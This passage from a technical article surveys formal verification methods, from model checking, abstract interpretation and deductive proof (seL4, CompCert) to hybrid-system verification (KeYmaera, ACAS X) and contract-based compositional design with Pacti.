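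Many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon therefore turned to P, an existing language for describing a design as state machines that exchange messages, and has developed it since 2019. The S3 storage team used P to remove several design bugs early when it redesigned S3 so that a read always returns the latest write. DynamoDB's engineers also used P, but this did not prevent the race in the software that managed DynamoDB's network addresses.

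Checking a design does not check the code that programmers write from it. Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement, has a TLA+ specification of its core, but *finding bugs in raft implementations*, by the testing-tool vendor Antithesis, describes faults in programs that implement it. Amazon partly addresses this problem with PObserve, a tool that compares the logs of running systems with the P model. PObserve covers only the executions that take place.

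Brooker and Desai also describe failures that these models capture poorly. A system can become overloaded and stay that way after the original cause has gone, because programs keep retrying failed requests. Amazon studies this behaviour mainly through simulation.

### Handling sets of states at once

The result for the repaired protocol covers two workers. With 20 workers, there would be 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion, before any worker had written anything. This is the state explosion described earlier.

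*Symbolic* model checkers describe these states with a formula instead of listing them. The formula "No worker has finished, and the record and all the notes hold 0" covers all 3.5 billion. The checker starts with a formula for the initial state and calculates a second formula that covers all the states reachable in one step. It combines the two and repeats the process until a step adds no new states. It then checks whether any state satisfies the final formula but violates the specification.

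Many tools store the formulas as *binary decision diagrams*, charts of yes-or-no questions that share their repeated parts. A diagram can be tiny when the states follow a regular pattern, but for some systems it grows nearly as large as the list it was meant to replace.

*Bounded* model checking instead gives a SAT solver a formula of the kind described earlier, whose solutions are runs of k steps that end in a violation. The solver finds no solution for the original protocol when k is 5, but when k is 6 it finds a run like the one in the table. Some bounded model checkers, such as CBMC, work directly on C code, so nobody has to write a separate model. If the solver finds no violation, however, that rules out violations only in runs up to the chosen length. Six steps are enough here because every run has ended by then. A flight controller takes ten or more readings a second for hours, so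 its runs are far too long to check this way.

### Refining a model automatically

Real plan numbers might have 64 bits, which gives far too many values to list. An abstraction can replace them with a few yes-or-no questions, and *counterexample-guided refinement* is a way for software to choose the questions. On the repaired protocol it could work like this:

1. *Abstract.* The tool keeps the workers' positions and replaces the record's number with the answers to two questions from the specification: is it at least 1, and is it at least 2? It leaves out the notes.
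2. *Check.* Without the notes, the model has to allow either result whenever a worker checks its plan. The model checker reports a violation in which B reads the record, fails its check and finishes while the record still holds 0.
3. *Test the counterexample.* The tool replays this run on the real protocol. B's note would be 0, so B would pass the check. The alarm is false.
4. *Refine.* The tool adds the question whose answer was missing, whether B's note is at least 2, and starts again.

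The next round produces a similar false alarm about A, so the tool adds a question about A's note and then finds no violation. Because the abstraction is sound, the protocol itself must be safe. On the original protocol, the tool would eventually find a counterexample that does replay and report it as a real bug.

The person supplies only the program and the specification. But the process may never end, because the tool can keep adding questions without finding the necessary ones.

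### Abstract interpretation and Astrée

*Abstract interpretation* uses abstractions that people design in advance for a whole class of programs. The simplest tracks the range of each number instead of its exact value. In the example, the record starts at 0 and workers may write 1 or 2, so its range is 0 to 2. If a program uses the record to pick an entry from a table numbered 0 to 2, that range is enough to prove that the program never reads outside the table.

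Tracking ranges is not enough to prove the specification. When B finishes, the range still includes 0 and 1, so the tool raises an alarm. That alarm is correct for the original protocol but false for the repaired one. To avoid the false alarm, the tool would have to track relations between values, such as that no note is ever newer than the record.

Ranges are very effective for long loops. The testing section described a 64-bit counter that causes a fault only after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. An analyser might follow the first few steps, as the range grows from 0 to 1 to 2, and then extend the range to the largest value the counter can hold, which reveals the possible fault almost at once. Extending the range this way can also cause false alarms, so the analyser then uses any limits in the program to shrink it again.

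Airbus used this method on flight software. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a tool that looks for errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and reading outside a table. In November 2003, Astrée analysed the A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on a PC. It raised no alarms. Under the tool's assumptions, this proved that the program had no errors of the kinds Astrée checks for. Airbus began using an extended version for the A380 in late 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight.

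Getting to zero alarms was the hard part. If only 1% of a program's operations cause false alarms, engineers have a thousand to investigate in a program with 100,000 operations. Two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, explain that the tool's builders first had to specialise it for a family of programs, and its users then had to tune it for each program. Flight software, for example, contains many digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining it with their own earlier outputs. Simple ranges for a filter's values can grow without limit, so Astrée has an abstraction designed for filters.

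Astrée also requires programs that do not call themselves or request extra memory while running. Programs with several interacting threads, like the two workers, are even harder to analyse. The French research agency ANR reports that, after four years of work, a version of Astrée extended for such programs could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus program, "albeit with many alarms".

### Deductive proof

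In a deductive proof, a person supplies the main ideas and the computer checks every step. Software that does this, such as Isabelle, Lean and Coq (now Rocq), is called a *proof assistant*.

For the repaired protocol, one could try using the specification itself as the invariant, which requires the record to be at least as new as the plan of every finished worker. This holds at the start, when no worker has finished. Reading does not affect it, and a conditional write never makes the record older. But the invariant is not enough to prove that the check preserves it. A worker fails the check and finishes when its plan is no newer than its note, and the invariant does not relate the note to the record.

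The person therefore has to strengthen the invariant by adding that the record is at least as new as every worker's note. Each step now preserves both conditions:

- *Read.* The note becomes equal to the record.
- *Check.* A worker that fails has a plan no newer than its note, which is no newer than the record, so it can safely finish. Resetting the note to 0 does no harm.
- *Write.* The record becomes the newer of its old value and the worker's plan. It never gets older, so everything that was true of it before remains true.

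Refinement found the same connection automatically, using questions about the notes, but only for two workers. This proof covers any number of workers. It fails on the original protocol at the write step, where A can replace plan 2 with plan 1.

### seL4

Finding invariants like this took most of the effort in the best-known proof about an operating system, which concerns the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows.

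The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed version with the data structures, and the C code. It then proved that each lower level behaves only in ways that the level above permits. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, even when it runs malicious programs. Linking the top two levels was the larger part of the work, and 80% of that effort went into the more than 150 invariants the proof needed.

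The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were spent on proving seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods. Designing and programming the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years.

Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or missing checks, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. Heiser (2009), a member of the team, counts roughly 150 more in the design and 150 in the specification.

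The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. A later proof showed that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so the team no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. To make the kernel easier to verify, the team also designed it to run on a single processor and to allow interrupts only rarely, which avoided most interleavings like those of A and B.

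### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and it comes with a proof that it translates correctly. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the theorem as

Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B imply C ⇓ B

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and "⇓ B" means that a program runs with the visible behaviour B. The theorem covers every B except those in which the source program does something undefined, such as reading outside an array. If the compiler succeeds, the compiled program therefore behaves as the source program does. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful.

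The verified part of the compiler translates a program in 14 stages, each with its own proof. For some difficult stages, the team left the translation code unproved and wrote a verified checker that rejects incorrect results. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, reports that the work took 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years.

### Faults in verified systems

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. *QED at Large* (2020) divides it into models of parts such as the processor, parts that have no model, and the tools that check the proof. Researchers have found faults in all three.

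One test of CompCert used Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. The testers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They reported 325 bugs across eleven compilers, most of them in the widely used GCC and LLVM. CompCert had six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Its model of the processor also left out a limit on the size of a number, which led to faulty code that a later tool rejected. After six years of processor time, the testers had found no bugs in the verified stages that improve a program's speed, where other compilers had many.

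Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list later faults. Unverified code for copying blocks of memory produced wrong instructions, without warning, on four families of processors. They also cite an average of one critical bug found each year in Coq, but think a proof is very unlikely to exploit one by accident.

Engineers can shrink a trusted base after finding such faults. Framatome uses the CompCert compiler to build protection systems for nuclear reactors. To speed up memory copying, Berard and Kreckel (2026) added a proved version of this step to a variant of the compiler, as described in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*.

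In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months examining three systems that keep data on several computers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the code connecting the verified program to the network and disk, three in verification tools and two in specifications. They found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right.

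One of the bugs closely resembles the fault in the two-worker example. A system called Chapar had a valid proof, but the proof assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once. The method Chapar used to send messages can deliver them twice, so a repeated message could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one.

These three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the bugs do suggest where to concentrate testing. The seL4 developers, for instance, still test their kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes to be correct.

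### The cost per line

seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and each person-year of proof covered about 435 lines of code. Cousot (2007), one of Astrée's creators, gives the A380's primary flight control software as a million lines. At seL4's rate, a proof of that size would take about 2,300 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel would need only six person-years, because the tools now existed, but even that rate implies almost 700 for the A380.

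The cost looks lower when compared with other ways of getting strong assurance. Heiser puts the seL4 verification at $6 million, or about $690 a line. An industry rule of thumb for one of the strictest security certifications was $10,000 a line, which would have come to $87 million for seL4. But most software never goes through such a certification, so for most companies the alternative is ordinary testing.

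Changing a verified program requires further proof work. Klein and colleagues needed one day to add a simple operation to seL4 and less than a week to update the proof. A major extension, which increased the prototype's code by 37% and changed another 12%, took one and a half to two person-years to re-verify, about a third of the earlier effort. Changes to existing features were harder still when they broke invariants that other proofs relied on. This is a serious drawback for the many programs whose owners keep adding to them.

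Companies therefore reserved full proofs for small pieces of code that change slowly and protect everything around them. A kernel is a good choice because a few thousand verified lines can keep millions of unverified ones from interfering with each other. Amazon uses proofs for the rules that determine who may access data and for part of the barrier between customers' virtual machines. Astrée can handle much larger programs because it proves only the absence of certain errors, so software that passes its analysis could still steer an aircraft the wrong way.

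*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) found that there was still considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proofs were practical outside a few expensive projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the main obstacle had always been the human effort of writing the proofs. AI systems began to reduce that effort sharply in 2026.

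## How are software and physical motion verified together?

Engineers verify software and motion together by describing both in one mathematical model, a *hybrid system*, and proving that none of its executions breaks the specification. The methods in the previous section suit programs, whose state changes in separate steps. But a car keeps moving between those steps, and its software affects how it moves.

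In 1990 neither computer scientists nor control engineers could analyse software and physical motion together. That year DARPA held a meeting in Pacifica, California, about software for directing land, sea and air forces in battle. In Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Anil Nerode on hybrid systems control*, Nerode, a logician at Cornell, recalls that the first day showed that the software industry "had not a clue" how to write or verify such programs for continuous machines. That evening he wrote a new definition of the problem, under which proving that a program controls a machine correctly means showing that every mixed sequence of digital and continuous steps meets the specification. By his account, the meeting adopted this definition the next day.

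Wolf Kohn, then an engineer at Boeing, remembers the proposal as more of a joint effort. In Muehlhauser's *Wolf Kohn on hybrid systems control*, he says that he and Nerode moved to a corner and worked it out together. Nerode then organised workshops at Cornell for program verifiers and control engineers, because each group lacked knowledge the other had. The verifiers did not know continuous mathematics. The control engineers had a sound theory for linear systems, but handled highly non-linear ones by patching linear pieces together and running simulations.

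### Hybrid automata

The standard model of a hybrid system is a *hybrid automaton*, which has:

- a set of *modes*, such as Drive and Brake
- differential equations for each mode, which describe how quantities change while the system is in it
- *jumps* between modes, with conditions for when they can happen and any sudden changes they make to the variables.

The car from the first section needs three variables: its distance d from the obstacle, its speed v, and a clock t. A prime marks a rate of change, so d′ = −v means the distance shrinks at the car's speed. In Brake, v′ = −b until the car stops. In Drive, v′ can be anything up to a maximum acceleration A. The clock runs at the same rate in both modes. When it reaches ε seconds, the software reads d and v, chooses a mode, and resets the clock to zero.

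An execution alternates between stretches of motion and jumps. The model does not specify the exact acceleration, so a proof about the model covers every driving program that keeps acceleration below A and chooses its modes by the same rule.

### A braking proof with decisions

The earlier proof covered a car that was already braking. This car may accelerate, and its software can change its mind only every ε seconds, so it needs a rule for when Drive is safe. In the worst case, the car accelerates at A for the whole interval and then has to brake:

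1. During the interval it covers εv + Aε²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + Aε.
2. Stopping from that speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres, which equals v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).
3. Adding the two distances gives the rule for choosing Drive:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car needs 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres.

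A programmer might forget the interval and test only for the 40 metres the car needs to stop. With the obstacle 41 metres away, the software would choose Drive. A tenth of a second later, the car could be 38.99 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20.2 metres per second and needing 40.8 metres to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 4 metres per second.

With the correct rule, the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, which means the car still has room to stop. In Brake, v² − 2bd does not change, as the first section showed. In Drive, the rule leaves enough room to stop at the end of the interval and at every earlier moment, because a shorter burst of acceleration uses less road. Jumps change neither d nor v. Therefore, if the invariant holds at the start, it always holds, and d never falls below zero.

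The rule itself is not an invariant. Accelerating can use up the extra margin, and the software must then choose Brake.

### Reach sets

The braking proof depends on someone finding the invariant. A more automatic method is to calculate the *reach set*, the set of all states the system can reach. If it contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Tools can rarely calculate this set exactly, so they calculate an *over-approximation*, a larger set that includes it. As with any sound abstraction, if the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe.

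Suppose the car starts braking at 19 to 21 metres per second, with the obstacle 50 to 52 metres away. After one second, its speed is between 14 and 16 metres per second and its distance from the obstacle is between 31.5 and 35.5 metres. A tool could store these ranges as a rectangle, but the rectangle would include impossible states, such as a car travelling at 16 metres per second 35.5 metres from the obstacle. A car at that speed must have started at 21 metres per second, so it is at most 33.5 metres away. The impossible states are harmless here, but in other systems they can accumulate with each step until the set includes an unsafe state and the tool raises a false alarm. Tools reduce this error by using shapes that fit the possible states more closely, such as polyhedra and ellipsoids.

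No program can calculate exact reach sets for all hybrid automata, because a continuous variable can store a whole number of any size. For example, the value 1/2ⁿ can represent n. To add one, this variable falls at a rate of 1 while another rises from zero at a rate of ½. When the first reaches zero, the second holds half the original value, which represents n + 1. With a few such variables as memory, a hybrid automaton can simulate any computer program and enter a particular mode only if the program finishes. An exact reach set would show whether the automaton ever enters that mode, and therefore whether the program finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

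This construction needs unrealistic precision. A variable would have to be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰ just to store the number 100. Researchers therefore often ask whether a system is *robustly* safe, meaning safe with some margin. Mitra and colleagues explain that a finite number of simulations can settle this question for some systems over a limited period. For each simulated run, a tool calculates a surrounding tube that contains every execution starting nearby, and enough tubes together cover every possible starting state.

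A computer can find exact answers for some restricted classes of automata. In one class, the only continuous variables are clocks. In another, variables change at constant rates and must be reset whenever their rate changes. For these classes, an algorithm can build a finite state machine that mimics the automaton exactly and then search it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call such restrictions artificial. For example, the braking car breaks the reset rule because it keeps its speed when it switches from Drive to Brake.

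In 2013, Mitra and colleagues thought fully automatic analysis was becoming feasible for linear systems with about a dozen continuous variables. Later tools can handle much larger linear systems, but non-linear systems remain much harder to analyze.

### Differential dynamic logic

The computer scientist André Platzer developed a logic for proving facts about hybrid systems without fixing their numbers in advance. One reason was a model of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which he describes in Muehlhauser's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*. Its designers had used a few simulations to choose the point where a train starts to brake, and a small increase in speed caused a collision in the model. The car has the same problem if its software always brakes at 43 metres. That is enough at 20 metres per second, but at 21 the car needs 44.1 metres even if it brakes at once.

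*Differential dynamic logic* puts the program and the physics into one formula. Platzer, in *ETCS Verification*, gives an example for a train at position p that has permission to travel as far as e:

v² ≤ 2b(e − p) → [a := ∗; ?a ≤ −b; p′ = v, v′ = a] p ≤ e

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". Inside them, a := ∗ picks any acceleration, ?a ≤ −b discards every choice except braking at b or harder, and the equations describe how the train moves. If the train has room to stop at the start, it never passes e as long as it brakes at b or harder.

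Engineers often cannot solve the equations of motion, or cannot use the solutions. The logic lets them reason about rates of change instead. In the train example, v² − 2b(e − p) changes at the rate 2v(a + b). This rate is zero or negative while the train moves forward and brakes at b or harder. The quantity starts at or below zero, so it never rises above zero. Platzer calls a condition proved this way a *differential invariant*.

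The proof assistant KeYmaera checks proofs about software and physical motion together. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) uses it to prove that trains following the ETCS protocol do not collide, even when disturbances affect their motion. The paper also proves that trains can make progress, which collision safety alone does not guarantee, because a protocol could prevent collisions by keeping every train stopped. KeYmaera verified the 13 properties in the paper's technical report almost fully automatically. These proofs apply to a model of the protocol, not to the equipment installed on trains.

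Researchers have also used the method to find faults in other designs. A collaborator of Platzer's used KeYmaera to check the controllers of a robot that operates at the base of the skull. Its developers had followed the best current practice and examined the controllers closely, but he found two subtle flaws, one of them a timing error caused by the robot's inertia. The Engineer reported that Platzer and Edmund Clarke found a flaw in aircraft avoidance manoeuvres that could have caused a mid-air collision.

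A proof can also expose an assumption that nobody has noticed. Platzer's group verified a controller for a ground robot among obstacles that could move anywhere. The robot kept away from narrow doorways, which frustrated the researchers who tried it. They realised that something could rush out from behind a corner of the doorway, out of the robot's sight. A separate controller, built without verification, had treated walls as fixed and ignored this danger, and it sometimes collided. Platzer learned that partly hidden obstacles had caused trouble in practice too.

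### Checking ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace an older one. It tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the system's developers on a version called run 13.

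The system takes its advice from a huge table of scores. A computer had filled in the table by weighing the estimated risk of collision against the disruption of alerting the pilot. The table was too large to verify directly, so the researchers went around it:

1. For each kind of advice, they worked out a *safe region*. If a pilot follows the advice from any position and speed in this region, the other aircraft cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.
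2. They used KeYmaera to prove that these regions are correct for a hybrid model of the two aircraft. Pilots in the model may react late and may climb or descend faster than the advice requires.
3. They compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

If the pilot took three seconds to react, the table gave advice outside the safe region at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, even though other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no available advice was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate.

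A second comparison, which assumed that pilots react at once, gave a similar figure of 2.4%. In one case it found, an aircraft was climbing and would have passed the other safely, but the table advised the pilot not to climb, which put the aircraft on course for a near-collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a very similar case that the developers had also found through simulation, so the proof was not the only way to find such faults.

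Later advice could correct many of the 15 billion cases. The 2015 comparisons assumed pilots would follow the same advice forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. When the researchers allowed for a later correction, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would respond.

The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart in height, and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. The pilot's aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest later advice is 2,500, so no correction can prevent a near-collision. Initial advice to climb would have prevented it.

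Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification, because it covers only the grid points. Between grid points, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points, so it can choose advice that is not the best at any of them. Jeannin and colleagues also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) relaxed the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make their own decisions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has a way to escape.

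The safe regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them for later versions. Changing the form of a proof takes more work. The team used one description of each region for the proof and another for checking the table, and had to show that the two descriptions were equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which studies how to restructure hybrid models without losing their proofs, uses this case as an example because researchers had to transfer the safety result by hand.

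### What Alice's other parts had to guarantee

After Alice stuttered at the intersection, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues built a hybrid model of the van and its path follower. In the model, the planner could send any path, and the brakes could come on at any time. They then worked out what the planner and brakes would have to guarantee to keep the van close to its path.

The path follower uses two errors: e₁, the van's distance from the path, and e₂, the angle between its heading and the path. At regular intervals it sets the steering angle to −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂, where k₁ and k₂ are fixed positive numbers. The model also limits the steering angle in proportion to speed, which the researchers describe as a cautious simplification of the real limit on how fast the steering angle could change.

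A limit on e₁ alone is not an invariant, because a van just inside the limit but pointing outwards will soon cross it. The researchers therefore added limits on the calculated steering angle and on the speed. The speed needs a minimum as well as a maximum, because a slow van cannot steer sharply.

The proof that the van stays within all these limits divides its states into two groups. If the van is close to a limit when the controller updates the steering, the new setting must turn it back before it crosses. If it is further away, the next update must come before it can reach the limit. The braking car works the same way, since it can accelerate only if it will still have enough road to stop when the controller makes its next decision.

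The proof works only if the other parts meet certain conditions:

- The brakes come on only above a certain speed and release before the van becomes too slow to steer.
- Each straight stretch of the path is long enough for the turn that follows. A longer stretch allows a sharper turn, because the van has time to settle onto its line.
- A new path starts at the van's current position and points roughly the way it is facing, and the van is not moving too fast when it arrives.

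Under these conditions, limits that allow sharper turns also require the brakes to come on only at higher speeds. The team had never calculated this trade-off, and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. In simulation, the van completed a sharp left turn when the path met the conditions, and the stuttering returned when it did not. The researchers concluded that the problem came from an unfortunate choice of parameters, not an inherent flaw in the design.

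The researchers knew which fault they were looking for, and finding the invariant took considerable skill. In a much simpler example with one continuous variable, software found an invariant automatically, but its range of 0.8 to 1.2 was looser than the 0.9 to 1.1 the researchers had proved by hand. Even so, the analysis gave engineers formulas for when a turn is too sharp or a speed too slow, which they could have built into the planner before the race.

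### Generating a safe controller

Tabuada prefers to have a computer generate the controller instead of verifying one a person wrote. As he explained to MIRI, his method first replaces the physics with a finite model that behaves the same way up to a chosen precision. If the model can be wrong by half a metre, engineers can require the modelled car to stop half a metre early, and the real one will still be safe.

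The computer then treats the problem as a game between the program and its environment. Suppose a car moves along a row of squares at a speed of 0 to 3 squares per turn. Each turn, the program raises, lowers or keeps the speed, changing it by at most one, and the car moves that many squares. If the car is moving, the environment may push it one square further. The program loses if the car runs out of free squares. The computer works backwards from the crashes:

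1. It removes every state in which the environment can force a crash this turn. At speed 2 the program can slow to 1, but a push could still move the car two squares, so it needs at least two free squares. At speed 3 it needs three.
2. It removes every state from which the environment can force the car into one already removed. At speed 3 with three or four free squares, the car could end up at speed 2 with fewer than two, so these states go as well. Speed 3 now needs five free squares.
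3. It repeats this step until nothing changes. Here the next round removes nothing.

The program may make any move that keeps the car within the remaining states, whatever the environment does. At speed 2 with seven free squares, the car can keep its speed but not raise it. The remaining states are an invariant that no one had to devise by hand.

The drawback is state explosion. If the computer divides each continuous variable into 100 ranges, two variables, such as speed and distance, give 10,000 combinations, and six give a trillion. Nerode, who has generated controllers commercially in a few cases, said the mathematics required and the size of the computations had discouraged work in the field.

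This is why Tabuada wants engineers to accept a narrower range of designs. His example of a car that may act on a single delay, but not on the average of several, comes from *timed automata*, the clock-only systems whose reach sets a computer can find exactly. Their rules may compare a timer, or the difference between two timers, only with a constant. A computer limited to this class may miss a smoother or less cautious controller outside it. If it finds no controller, a safe one may still exist outside the class.

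Tabuada was using these techniques for walking robots and, with Toyota and Ford, for adaptive cruise control and lane-departure systems. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues combine proof and synthesis in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. Their controller uses conditions already proved safe to choose among sequences of actions, and can switch between them as its priorities change.

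Both approaches still need a model of the surroundings. Kohn told Muehlhauser that combining a model of the desired behaviour with a model of the safety rules works only in "semi-closed, quasi-stationary systems", which have few outside inputs and change slowly. For large autonomous systems, he proposed adding software agents that monitor for likely failures and design repairs during operation.

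## Can a large system be verified one part at a time?

Engineers can verify a large system one part at a time if they state exactly what each part needs from the others and what it provides in return, and if the parts affect one another only in the ways stated. This could save a lot of work. If each of Alice's 48 programs had only ten states, the whole system would have 10⁴⁸ combined states, but checking each program separately would cover only 480 states in total. The engineers would then have to show that each program's needs are met by what the others provide.

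### Contracts

A *contract* pairs an assumption A about a part's surroundings with a guarantee G about what the part does. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) treats both as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible history of all the system's quantities. A part meets its contract if G holds in every behaviour where its surroundings satisfy A, and the contract places no limits on what the part does in other behaviours.

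One contract *refines* another if it works in at least the same surroundings and promises at least as much there. Brakes that stop a car within 40 metres on wet or dry roads refine a contract that requires 50 metres on dry roads. In symbols, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if

A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′

where ¬A means every behaviour outside A. A manufacturer can then replace a part with one that has a refined contract, without checking the rest of the system again.

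Two contracts *compose* into a contract for the combined system:

- Assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂)
- Guarantee: (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂)

The guarantee means that both parts meet their contracts. The first term of the assumption requires the surroundings to satisfy both parts' assumptions. The other two terms cover behaviours in which a part's assumption holds but its guarantee fails, which never happens with correct parts. These terms allow one part to satisfy the other's assumption. If G₁ ensures A₂, the surroundings have to ensure only A₁.

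Suppose one circuit accepts inputs up to 2 and never outputs more than its input. It feeds a second circuit that accepts inputs only up to 1. The composed contract accepts inputs only up to 1, because a larger input could make the first circuit output a value that the second does not accept.

### A planner and a steering controller

The same calculation can expose a design error in a vehicle. Take an invented van with 3 metres between its axles and two contracts:

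- *Path planner.* It assumes nothing. It guarantees that the path's curvature (one divided by the radius of the turn) never exceeds 0.15 per metre.
- *Steering controller.* It assumes that, at speeds up to 3 metres per second, the path never requires the wheels to turn faster than 0.2 radians per second. It guarantees that the van stays within 0.3 metres of the path.

The tightest turn needs a wheel angle of about 0.42 radians. The planner's contract allows it to go from a straight line to that turn within one metre. At 2 metres per second, the wheels would have half a second to reach the angle, so they would have to turn at about 0.85 radians per second, four times the limit.

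When engineers compose the contracts, the limit on steering rate therefore remains as an assumption. But the planner's path determines the steering rate, so nothing outside the two parts can satisfy that assumption. The engineers learn this before anyone drives the van. Alice's designers had made a similar assumption about steering, but only informally.

The planner can also repair the design by limiting σ, the change in curvature per metre of path. The wheel angle changes by at most 3σ radians per metre, or 9σ per second at 3 metres per second. If the planner guarantees that σ is at most 0.02, the rate is at most 0.18 radians per second and the contracts fit. The path then needs 7.5 metres to go from straight to its tightest turn. If the junction is too small for that, the van has to slow down. At 1 metre per second, 2.25 metres is enough.

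Engineers can also directly calculate a contract for a missing part. An operation called the *quotient* derives it from the contract for the whole system and the contracts of the parts they already have.

### Circular assumptions

Contracts can appear to fit together when each only relies on the other. Suppose each of two cars has a contract that guarantees it will stay in its lane as long as the other car does. If both swerve at once, neither has broken its contract, because each car's assumption was false. The two contracts therefore don't prove that the cars will stay in their lanes.

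Adding time can make the argument valid. Suppose both cars start in their lanes, and each is guaranteed to stay in its lane for the next moment if the other has stayed in its lane so far. Neither can leave first, and they cannot leave together, so both stay.

Circular assumptions are common in autonomous vehicles. A van's planner may assume that the van is close to its path, while the controller assumes that each new path starts close to the van. Engineers have to prove such conditions together, as a single invariant.

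### Composing contracts by computer

The composition formula produces longer expressions with each added part, until neither people nor software can use them. The tool Pacti keeps them short by removing every quantity that is internal to the combined system. The resulting contract may assume slightly more about the surroundings, or guarantee slightly less, than the exact one. This is safe because a system that meets the exact contract also meets the looser one. Pacti rejects circular assumptions as "not composable".

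Incer and colleagues tried Pacti on four problems. In one, it worked out the safe moves at each step for five small robots, which crossed a grid without colliding. In another, it helped choose a sensor for a genetically engineered bacterium and reported an error for sensors whose output the next part could not use. It also calculated how reliably a car must recognise pedestrians for the whole car to meet its requirement.

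The fourth problem involved digital arithmetic. Pacti found that one adder could produce a number too large for the next, the kind of overflow that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket. For a simple filter, Pacti's contracts gave a maximum error of 0.769, while testing every input gave 0.688. The contract figure is too high because it is based on the assumption that every operation has its worst error at the same time, but calculating it takes far less computation than testing every input.

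These examples have only a few parts each, so they are weak evidence about large systems. The 2023 version of Pacti also accepts only linear inequalities. In the van example, steering rate depends on σ multiplied by speed, so an engineer would have to fix the maximum speed first. Pacti does not check that a real component meets its contract, so someone has to establish that separately, by proof or by testing.

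### An aircraft that taxis itself

Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, used contracts for an aircraft that drives itself from the gate to the runway. It must follow the centreline, stop before marked lines and obey speed limits. They divided the work among a route generator, a trajectory generator, a trajectory follower and a state estimator, which works out where the aircraft is. The division is correct if it meets two conditions:

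1. The parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole aircraft.
2. Each part's assumption follows from the assumption for the whole aircraft and the other parts' guarantees.

The guarantees in these conditions have the form G ∪ ¬A, so the promises of the two swerving cars would fail the second one.

A route can include any number of stops, so the researchers used induction. They showed that the design works for a route with no intermediate stops, and that if it works for some number of stops, it works for one more. The induction depends on the aircraft finishing each stretch at rest and near its expected position, which are the conditions assumed at the start of the next stretch.

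They wanted to learn where the method causes trouble, and they found many problems. Writing the models was slow and needed specialists. There were no ready-made libraries for ideas such as routes and trajectories, so they had to spell out even elementary facts, for instance that a point inside a small circle is also inside a larger one around the same centre. When a check failed, the solver's output no longer resembled the original problem, which made it hard to see what to change.

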